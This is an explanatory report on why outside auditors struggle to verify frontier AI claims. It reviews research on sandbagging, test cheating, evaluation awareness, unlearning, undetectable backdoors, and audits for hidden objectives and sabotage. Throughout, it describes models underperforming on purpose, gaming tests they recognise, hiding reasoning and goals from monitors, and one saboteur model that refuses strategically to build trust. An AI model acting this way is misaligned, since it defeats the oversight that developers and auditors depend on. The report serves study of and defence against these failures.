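# Why private auditors struggle to verify frontier AI, and the designs proposed to make their audits credible

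## What private auditors of frontier AI are asked to verify

In a third-party audit of frontier AI, an outside private body (the *third-party auditor*) checks what an AI company that trains models (the *developer*) claims about its most capable models and its own conduct, then reports a conclusion that others can use. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Illinois has the first state mandate for such audits, and six companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

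The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), gives two reasons for using outside assessors. A company that grades its own product has an incentive to be lenient, and outsiders bring expertise and perspectives that the company may lack. The Center also calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem.

A developer might publish the claim that its model cannot give expert help in making a biological weapon. Before testing that claim, an outside auditor has to decide what "expert help" means. It could mean answering hard virology questions correctly, working out why a lab procedure failed, or helping a novice get further than they would with a search engine. A model that does badly on one of these may do well on another.

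Next the outsider needs biologists who know the dangerous material well enough to write the tasks and grade the answers. The outsider also needs a copy of the model with weaker safeguards or none. The copy that customers use refuses dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures the refusals rather than what the model knows. Developers frequently give US government testers copies with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

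Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, a process called *elicitation*. A poor score may only mean that elicitation was weak, or it may mean that the model was *sandbagging*, deliberately underperforming on the test. A single dangerous answer refutes the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but useless answers support that claim only to the degree that the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

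### Abilities, tendencies and company conduct

A developer that says its strong model cannot help with a weapon may mean that the model, as sold, will not help, and that nobody will get hold of a copy that does. An auditor may therefore have to verify what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or what the company does, and each requires different evidence.

If a model truly lacks a dangerous ability, its refusals and the company's security measures matter little for that risk. Once it has the ability, preventing harm depends on those refusals and security measures. An auditor who has run only ability tests then knows that the danger exists but not whether it has been contained.

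A model's tendencies are hard to sample because it may act differently when it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. The team kept the tasks the same but varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but a model that took the user for an AI company's employee generally answered more carefully, and it reasoned at greater length and more critically. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that earlier models would at times give this away in their written reasoning, but that newer ones no longer do.

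Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is not convinced, because a sample of real use contains only problems that have already happened. His objection is strong for biological weapons, where the audit is meant to prevent even the first real case.

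Auditors are also asked to verify company conduct, which no test of a model can settle. They have to find out whether the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure against theft, which staff can use a copy of the model that does not refuse requests, and whether the company has kept to its *safety framework*, its published rules for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Taylor, in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), points to disclosures from the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organizations' systems during testing. An outsider who examines only the finished product would not look at what happened during testing. The evidence of company conduct is in logs, incident reports and employees' memories. Chiodo considers the employees the most important source, and thinks an auditor with a million documents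 gets no more done than an auditor with none.

### Kinds of checking

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that give very different assurance. Applied to the biological-weapons claim, they come out like this:

| Term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testers put the model through biology tasks and score the answers. The score is one input to an audit. |
| Compliance audit | An auditor checks whether the developer ran the biology tests that the law or its own safety framework requires, and acted on the results. |
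| Adequacy assessment | An auditor judges whether those tests and safeguards are enough to keep the risk acceptable. |
| Certification | A body states in writing that the model or the developer meets a named standard. |
| Accreditation | A public or recognized body vouches that the auditor is competent and independent. It need not examine the model at all. |

The difference between compliance and adequacy matters most. A developer could pass a compliance audit by promising to ask its model ten easy biology questions and then asking them. An adequacy assessment would catch that the test is too weak, but it requires the auditor to say how much risk is acceptable, and there is no settled answer to that question. Krywko reports that no standard yet exists even for what a rigorous audit involves.

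Accreditation takes several legal forms, including licensing, designation and registration, which differ in strictness. US bills and laws often call the approved private body an *independent verification organization*, or IVO. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would have a government office license and oversee IVOs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the draft would require developers to retain a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow its recommendations.

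### Where the four problems arise

In a typical arrangement, the developer supplies the model, the records, staff time and usually the fee, and the auditor returns a report. An accrediting body vouches for the auditor, and a government may write the standard, supervise the accrediting body and attach legal consequences to the result. The public and the developer's customers rely on the report without seeing the evidence behind it.

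To vouch that an auditor is qualified, an accrediting body has to know what competence the audit requires. For the biological-weapons claim, that would include expertise in machine learning, virology and computer security, and few organizations have all three.

Access is a problem for auditors because the developer decides how much to grant, unless a law provides otherwise. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. *White-box access* lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal computations. Neither includes the records and people needed to investigate the company's conduct.

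In the usual arrangement, *auditee pays*, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This creates a conflict of interest, because a strict auditor risks losing the client. Working closely with the company can also compromise an auditor's independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that a proposal to seat outside evaluators inside AI companies was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people above all, but he also warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with those people will find it hard to criticize them.

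Liability concerns the auditor and everyone who relied on the report. Suppose an auditor certifies the biological-weapons claim and someone then uses the model to make a weapon. The victims might sue the developer, the auditor or both. A *safe harbor* would legally protect a developer certified by an approved body, and *verifier immunity* would protect the auditor against claims for harm from a model it had assessed. If both applied, the victims might bear the whole loss from a wrong verdict. But without either protection, an auditor would risk its survival on a negative that no test can fully prove, and sensible firms might decline the work.

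### Private auditors or government testers

Governments already test frontier models, but the case for private auditors rests partly on their ability to recruit experts and act quickly. Most people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities work in or near AI companies, and a private body can compete for them on pay more freely than a civil service can. The US Tech Force, a program launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent into government, had hired just 10 employees by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. A private auditor can also rewrite its tests when a new model comes out, without waiting for an agency to write rules.

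The remaining argument is about state capacity. The main US federal testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer puts its funding this year at about $15 million, which the think tank IFP considers too little for its assigned tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an office able to evaluate catastrophic risks properly would cost $67–155 million a year to run, roughly four to ten times CAISI's current funding, plus $155–275 million to set up.

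But the British case weakens this argument. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Governments can apparently recruit competent testers if they fund the work, so the shortage in Washington looks more like the result of a budget decision than a general inability of governments to hire them.

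Government testing also has its own advantages. A public office takes no fee from the developer. It can hold classified knowledge, which matters when the test questions describe how to make a weapon. It can also build experience across companies. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Taylor argues for public, standardized tests so that anyone can interpret the results. Private auditors could run the same tests.

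A government tester answers to political leaders instead of a paying client. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. The center's page on NIST's website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from mid-June, so the stop was either partial or short. Transformer also notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

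### The federal framework of 2026

The closest thing the United States has to a government alternative to private audits is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Defense One reported that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

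The order explicitly does not require licensing or preclearance. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed either requirement without statutory authority.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't apply to the biological-weapons claim. That claim falls within the remit of CAISI, which covers biosecurity and chemical weapons and works through separate voluntary agreements with developers.

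*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the administration had settled the details of the tests. The administration did not publish them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on October 13. Outsiders know about it from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, and spreads the review across various officials instead of giving it to one office.

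Whether the framework is voluntary is also in dispute. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only as a limited preview, and a wide release had to wait for approval in July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, treats these steps and the secret framework together as licensing in practice. Developers will remember both episodes when deciding whether to volunteer. But the episodes came before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are better evidence of how this administration uses its leverage than of the framework's rules.

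Government testing removes the fee but does not avoid the four problems. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) quotes Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, who feared that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. Access still formally depends on the developer's consent. The order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so it offers no remedy for a verdict that is too lenient or too harsh.

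The public also gets no report. Tech Policy Press proposes judging the process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out what makes a model covered. It suggests keeping the hazardous test content classified and publishing the screen used to decide which models face review. Even then, a hospital choosing between two models would learn nothing from a classified result. A private audit with a published conclusion could help it, and this is a better argument for private auditors than the size of CAISI's budget.

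### Who can do this work today

Probably a handful of private bodies can audit a frontier developer, mostly small nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and they are better at testing models than at auditing companies. No firm count exists, and it would be hard to produce one without an agreed standard.

The main limit on these audits is a shortage of qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and that any role without a counterpart goes unaudited. By that measure, few outside bodies, if any, could audit a whole frontier developer. Developers compete for the same specialists and can usually offer more money. Experience is also scarce because auditors learn the work on frontier models and inside frontier companies, and the companies decide who gets in. The six companies in the White House accord are now recruiting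 from this pool to meet the same deadline.

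## Testing for abilities a model does not show

Most outside bodies that can do this work today specialize in testing what a model can do. As with the biological-weapons claim, one success proves that a model has an ability, but a team that fails to elicit it can't rule it out, because another team might succeed.

Auditors also need to check successes, because a model may seem to complete a hard task when it has really exploited a flaw in the task or its environment. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. An auditor can check the transcript for an exploit, but a failed attempt may leave no sign that the model could have succeeded.

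### What 300 failures show

If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a usable weapons answer out of a model and every attempt fails, they can say with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate per attempt is no higher than about 1%. If that rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is just under 0.01. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts (here 3/300), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

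A success rate of 1% still means about 10,000 successes in a million uses. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one is enough if they can recognize it. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to one in a million would take about three million failed attempts, all graded by people who know what a dangerous answer looks like.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the testers ask 10 questions 30 times each, and the model fails every repeat of a question for the same reason, they have only 10 independent trials. The upper bound on the model's success rate is then about 26%.

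The bound also applies only to use that resembles the test. If a model answers differently when a prompt looks like an exam, its success rate elsewhere could be anything up to 100%, even after 300 failures in exam conditions, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

### The auditing game

A model could fail to show an ability for several reasons. A dishonest developer could train it to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. A careless developer could try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. A capable model might also underperform on purpose to pursue a goal of its own.

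In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch this. Most of the researchers work at AISI, and the others work at the nonprofit FAR.AI or at Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks were general reasoning, coding, hacking puzzles, expert-written science questions and tic-tac-toe.

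The red team used password-locking, which meant training two of the models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could then use the password to confirm that the models still had the ability. Each of these sandbagging models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The other three models were benign, and the red team could not lower their scores by more than five points. It could give any model odd habits to confuse the blue team. An earlier auditing game, in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, had not tested for false alarms in this way.

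The blue team had the weights of all five models. In phase one it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activations, but could not train them. Phase two added 80 person-hours and permission to train on up to 16 correct worked answers per evaluation. The rules barred the team from comparing the five models with one another, because a real auditor often has a single untrusted model. The team could compare each one with a weaker model it knew to be benign.

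The table gives the blue team's overall credence, after each phase, that a model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on the hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
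| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team had classified one of the five models correctly after phase one, and two after phase two. In its first report it wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its credences are probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90% for a sandbagger and no more than 50% for a benign model, but the team still misclassified models in both phases.

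**Reading transcripts** had worked fairly well in an easier trial game, where it exposed one of two sandbaggers and the blue team accused no benign model. One of the trial models had sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate an actual weaker model, so it made no such mistakes, and the blue team could not find any suspicious examples. An AI agent reading Baobab's transcripts reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" and treated the model's 49.9% accuracy as a possible attempt to look average. The blue team distrusted Yew because it expected a larger model to do better, even though Yew was essentially the same model as the trusted reference.

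The team based most of its phase-one verdicts on prompting. It tried many system prompts and looked for surprising jumps in score. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by 8 points, which correctly made the team suspicious. But Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did, and irrelevant prompts sometimes improved benign models' scores as much as sensible prompts did. The team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious gain from an innocent one. It also tried and failed to get the models to incriminate themselves.

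**Probes**, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, did better. The blue team had trained them to separate honest statements from dishonest ones, and they gave high scores on Cedar across many tasks. But they also responded to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary chat. On Oak, the probe failed the team's own validation check. The probe results were the team's best evidence in phase one, but it gave them little weight because it was not sure that the probes measured deception at all.

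**Training on the task** was the most effective method. In phase two, the team trained four of the five models, using a single correct worked answer at a time, and measured how far their scores rose. The team had no time to train Yew, so its wrong verdict on that model stood. Cedar's score rose above even the level its password unlocked, which is how the team caught it. Training would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time before trying it. This method produced false alarms too, with Baobab gaining 10 points on the science questions and the trusted reference model gaining 10 on some of the reasoning tasks.

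Other kinds of training were less useful. Training on one task and testing on another revealed Cedar's hidden abilities but not Oak's, because Oak had only one hidden ability. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests mostly lowered their scores. After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the weights and breaking the activations down into interpretable features. Both gave some useful signals, but Taylor and colleagues did not find strong evidence that either would have changed the result.

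They conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers look into training the model on the test task before measuring dangerous abilities. Such training suits an auditor of the biological-weapons claim, who needs to know the highest score the model can reach but doesn't need to know why it first scored lower. Detection still matters because an auditor who learns that a developer or model deliberately hid one ability has reason to doubt all the other evidence they provided.

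An auditor can use this method only with permission to train the model, which black-box access does not include. The method also requires correct worked answers. For a weapons task, such an answer is itself dangerous, and for open-ended research, nobody may be able to write one. Oak's result suggests that an auditor can't avoid using dangerous answers by training the model on harmless biology and hoping that the weapons ability will surface too.

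Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to catch than in the experiment. A model without a built-in sandbagging policy might have to reason about how to underperform, and a monitor could read that reasoning. But it might also resist training by doing well where it detects training and underperforming elsewhere. The study can't give a detection rate because it used only ten models, counting the trial game, and one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model. It does show that a competent team with access to the weights and 160 person-hours can recommend the wrong model.

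### Models that recognize a test

The red team had to train its models to sandbag, but current models often recognize tests without such training. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to close to the US level in a few months.

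Suppose an auditor testing a model's tendencies runs 300 scenarios and sees no bad behavior. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of the runs and the auditor discards those, about 12 remain, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behavior rises from 1% to about 22%. Even this assumes that the 12 runs are typical and that the model wrote down any suspicions it had.

But a model can notice a test without behaving differently in it, and the evidence on whether models do behave differently is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests of AI agents with similar situations in real use. The tests measured how an agent responds to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it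 was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or false.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with the OpenAI result, because the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as announcing a test.

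In these results, the direction of the bias depends on the model and on what it takes the test to be about, which fits Transluce's finding that answers shift with who the model believes it is talking to. This is worse for auditors than a steady bias, because they could mark every result down if models always behaved better under test. An auditor can check for the problem by comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, but only the developer holds those records. The danger is narrower for ability tests, where recognizing the test matters only if the model also has a reason to do badly or has been trained to.

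Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS. That method may not keep working, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out any steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the AISI report on this ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten work could probably also decide to fail a question without the decision appearing in its written reasoning.

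### Whether removed knowledge is gone

A developer might try to avoid these problems by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. One method is *unlearning*, further training intended to erase particular facts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines knowledge as removed only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights and U is the unlearning process. This means that someone who studied the weights after unlearning would learn nothing about the answer. For example, the weights would look no different if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

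Nobody can compute how much information about a set of facts remains in a large model's weights after unlearning, so researchers tested for it indirectly. They took sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught the model the held-out facts, so any it recalled must have stayed in the weights.

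For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the untouched model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, at settings that left the model's other abilities largely intact. But for made-up birthdays that the researchers had only recently taught the model, recovery stayed below 35% with two of the three methods, which is close to guessing. A developer who demonstrates unlearning on freshly added facts may therefore lead an auditor to overestimate how well the method works.

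These are 2024 results, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and later methods may do better, but the logic of the test has not changed. Unlearning failed if the facts return, but facts that don't return may still be in the weights, for instance because each fact is hidden in a different place. Deeb and Roger say that their method does not guarantee removal.

Another approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they scored no better than chance on biological-threat questions that gave them no answer options to compare.

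The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier defenses, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This is much better evidence that the knowledge is absent than a low test score, because it suggests an attacker would need at least that much training and, more importantly, that much good text to restore it. The public question set and documents the researchers used had cost over $200,000 to make.

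Filtered models still did well when a prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a defense that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both a supplied passage and further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model's help. That is a fair reply for a small model that only repeats what it reads, but it is less reassuring for a frontier model, which might combine a dozen papers and work out why an experiment failed.

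The experiment also leaves open whether a much larger model could reconstruct the missing facts from the ordinary biology it keeps. The original multiple-choice questions were flawed too, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers had to remove the questions that a model could answer from the options alone. An auditor who skipped that step could report knowledge that the model doesn't have.

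For an audit, filtering has a clear advantage over unlearning because it leaves records. An auditor can inspect the developer's filtering rule, run the filter on a sample of the training data and count what it missed. When the study came out in August 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. An auditor with access to the company could ask for those details.

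### Backdoors that no test can find

A theorem in cryptography sets a limit on testing that more time and money cannot remove. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a malicious trainer who plants a backdoor in a model, so that anyone who knows a secret can control the model's output by changing its input. They call a backdoor undetectable if no feasible computation can tell the altered model from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

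They proved two results:

- **With black-box access.** A malicious trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any model. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.
- **With white-box access.** For models built by a particular family of methods, called learning over random features, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The trainer can use the prescribed algorithm and data, and needs to control only the random numbers. This proof assumes that a problem from lattice cryptography is hard to solve.

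The black-box result means that an auditor who only sends inputs and reads outputs cannot certify that *no* input makes the model misbehave, however many tests the audit runs. The white-box result is narrower because it concerns models that learn over random features, and developers do not build frontier language models that way. It shows that access to the weights does not guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor, but it doesn't show that every backdoor in a frontier model would survive inspection.

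Audits are still useful, because the theorem concerns a trainer who sets out to deceive, and much of what an auditor looks for results from haste, weak tests or wishful thinking. The backdoors it describes are also as hard for an outside attacker to find as for the auditor, so the danger comes from whoever holds the key. The risk therefore depends partly on who at the company could alter the training run and whether the change would appear in the logs. If an auditor supplied the random numbers and could confirm that the developer used them, the white-box construction would not work as described.

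Removing a backdoor may again be easier than detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and a different group of co-authors, showed that for some learning problems a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it. Experiments in the auditing game led to a similar conclusion.

### What an auditor can sign

An auditor can sign a statement about a model's knowledge if the statement describes what the testers did and claims only what the result supports.

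| Statement | Can an auditor sign it? |
|---|---|
| "The model completed this dangerous task." | Yes, after ruling out cheating. |
| "All 300 attempts failed, so the success rate on tasks like these, with this elicitation, is at most about 1%." | Yes, at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent and the model behaves the same way in use. |
| "The model still scored at chance after this much training on relevant text." | Yes, for that amount and kind of training. |
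| "The developer filtered its training data by this written rule." | Yes, with access to the data and the filter. |
| "The model does not know how to make this weapon." | No. Better elicitation may prove otherwise. |
| "Unlearning has erased this knowledge." | No. Retraining can refute this but not prove it. |
| "The model is not sandbagging." | No. Current methods miss sandbaggers and accuse benign models. |
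| "The model contains no backdoor." | No, at least not from tests of the model alone. |

An auditor should refuse to sign a claim that a model cannot give expert help with a biological weapon. The developer could instead make a narrower claim that an auditor could sign, for example that a named team of virologists and machine-learning specialists had the weights, permission to train the model and 500 hours, and did not get it past a stated score. Someone would still have to decide whether 500 hours is enough, which should depend on how much effort a real attacker might make.

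## The hidden-objective experiment and what each kind of access reveals

Finding a model's hidden objective is harder than testing for a dangerous ability because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, especially if the model has learned to deny having such an objective. Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on this problem, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers gave a version of Claude a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights or any of its training data.

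### Building a model with a secret

The secret aim concerned reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Because these programs have flaws, a model can learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that satisfy the user. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic built such a model and how they built a similar one.

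Anthropic's researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. Then they trained it to act on all but a few of the quirks, to see whether it would also exploit those it had only read about. The replicated model did, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Finally, the researchers trained the model to withstand questioning. Hiding the aim also served it, because one of the invented quirks was that reward models give low scores to any answer that admits to such flaws.

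According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Samuel Marks, a lead author, said such audits take a team a few days.

VentureBeat describes two techniques that exposed the aim. One made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide the aim only as the assistant, and Marks said the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". The other used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. Some features became active when the model was considering its aim, even during innocent conversations.

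The simulated user revealed information about the quirks in 1.2% of samples. A related method, in which the model continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, did so in 11.4%. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. Both methods work without the weights, but the auditor needs an interface that can bypass the usual chat format. The fourth team's failure is therefore weak evidence that outputs could not have revealed the aim. And because the three winning teams had both weights and training data, the game doesn't show which mattered more.

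An automated version of the experiment from July 2025 suggests that interpretability tools and search through the training data were both key to winning. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won the same game in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

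The replication, built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, was harder to audit from outside, because after its concealment training both persona tricks revealed almost nothing. One internal feature became active whenever the model exploited a quirk, whether by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film for no reason. But the same feature also responded to chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether a team would have recognized the feature as a clue.

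### When looking inside does not help

The hidden-objective experiment used only one model with one secret, which is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behavior per run and succeeded if one was right.

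With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without needing the model's weights. It used a second AI to write many different openings for the model to continue as plain text. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker concealment training. On models with stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered success by nearly four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and then gone through the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

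This is partly because noisy tools give investigators false leads. One white-box tool pushed the models' internal activity toward honesty, and they began reporting faults they did not have. The investigator succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool.

The two experiments gave investigators different access, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the original game's. The AuditBench investigator could not search the training data or train the models further, and it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Its best "black-box" tools also relied on access that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, such as writing the start of the model's reply. AuditBench is good evidence that giving auditors the weights is not enough, but much weaker evidence that they can manage with only the public product. All 56 models had hidden behaviors, so the benchmark also can't measure how often an investigator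 would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

Black-box questioning seems to work best on models that talk about their own biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested 163 models and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how often a black-box audit found it. But auditors worry most about models that don't reveal their biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviors would help with behaviors that arise naturally.

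A blind game at Anthropic did include innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed two benign models with three they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts, but the averages and summaries of about 2,100 conversations obscured them, and the researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This was an easy case because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

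### What each level of access shows and exposes

Each further kind of access lets an auditor answer a question that the others leave open, and each puts a different secret at risk.

| Access | Question an auditor can answer | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model do this when someone asks? | Little that customers can't see, though a rival could train a copy on enough answers |
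| Reasoning traces | What reasons did the model write down before it acted? | Worked reasoning, which is probably better material for a copy |
| Fine-tuning | Does further training bring out a hidden ability or behavior? | A version of the model that may lack its safeguards |
| Weights and internals | What does the model represent internally, and which inputs make it fail? | The whole product, if someone copies the weights |
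| Training data | Where could this behavior have come from? | Data sources, filtering methods and possible copyright violations |
| Company documents and staff | What did the company know, and what did it do about it? | Methods, plans, internal test results and past incidents |

**Reasoning traces** can change how an auditor interprets a good answer. In the sabotage game, an employee pressed a model to release another model without authorization, and the first model correctly refused. Its reasoning included the words "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic" and the idea that refusing might build trust if the request was a test. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favor.

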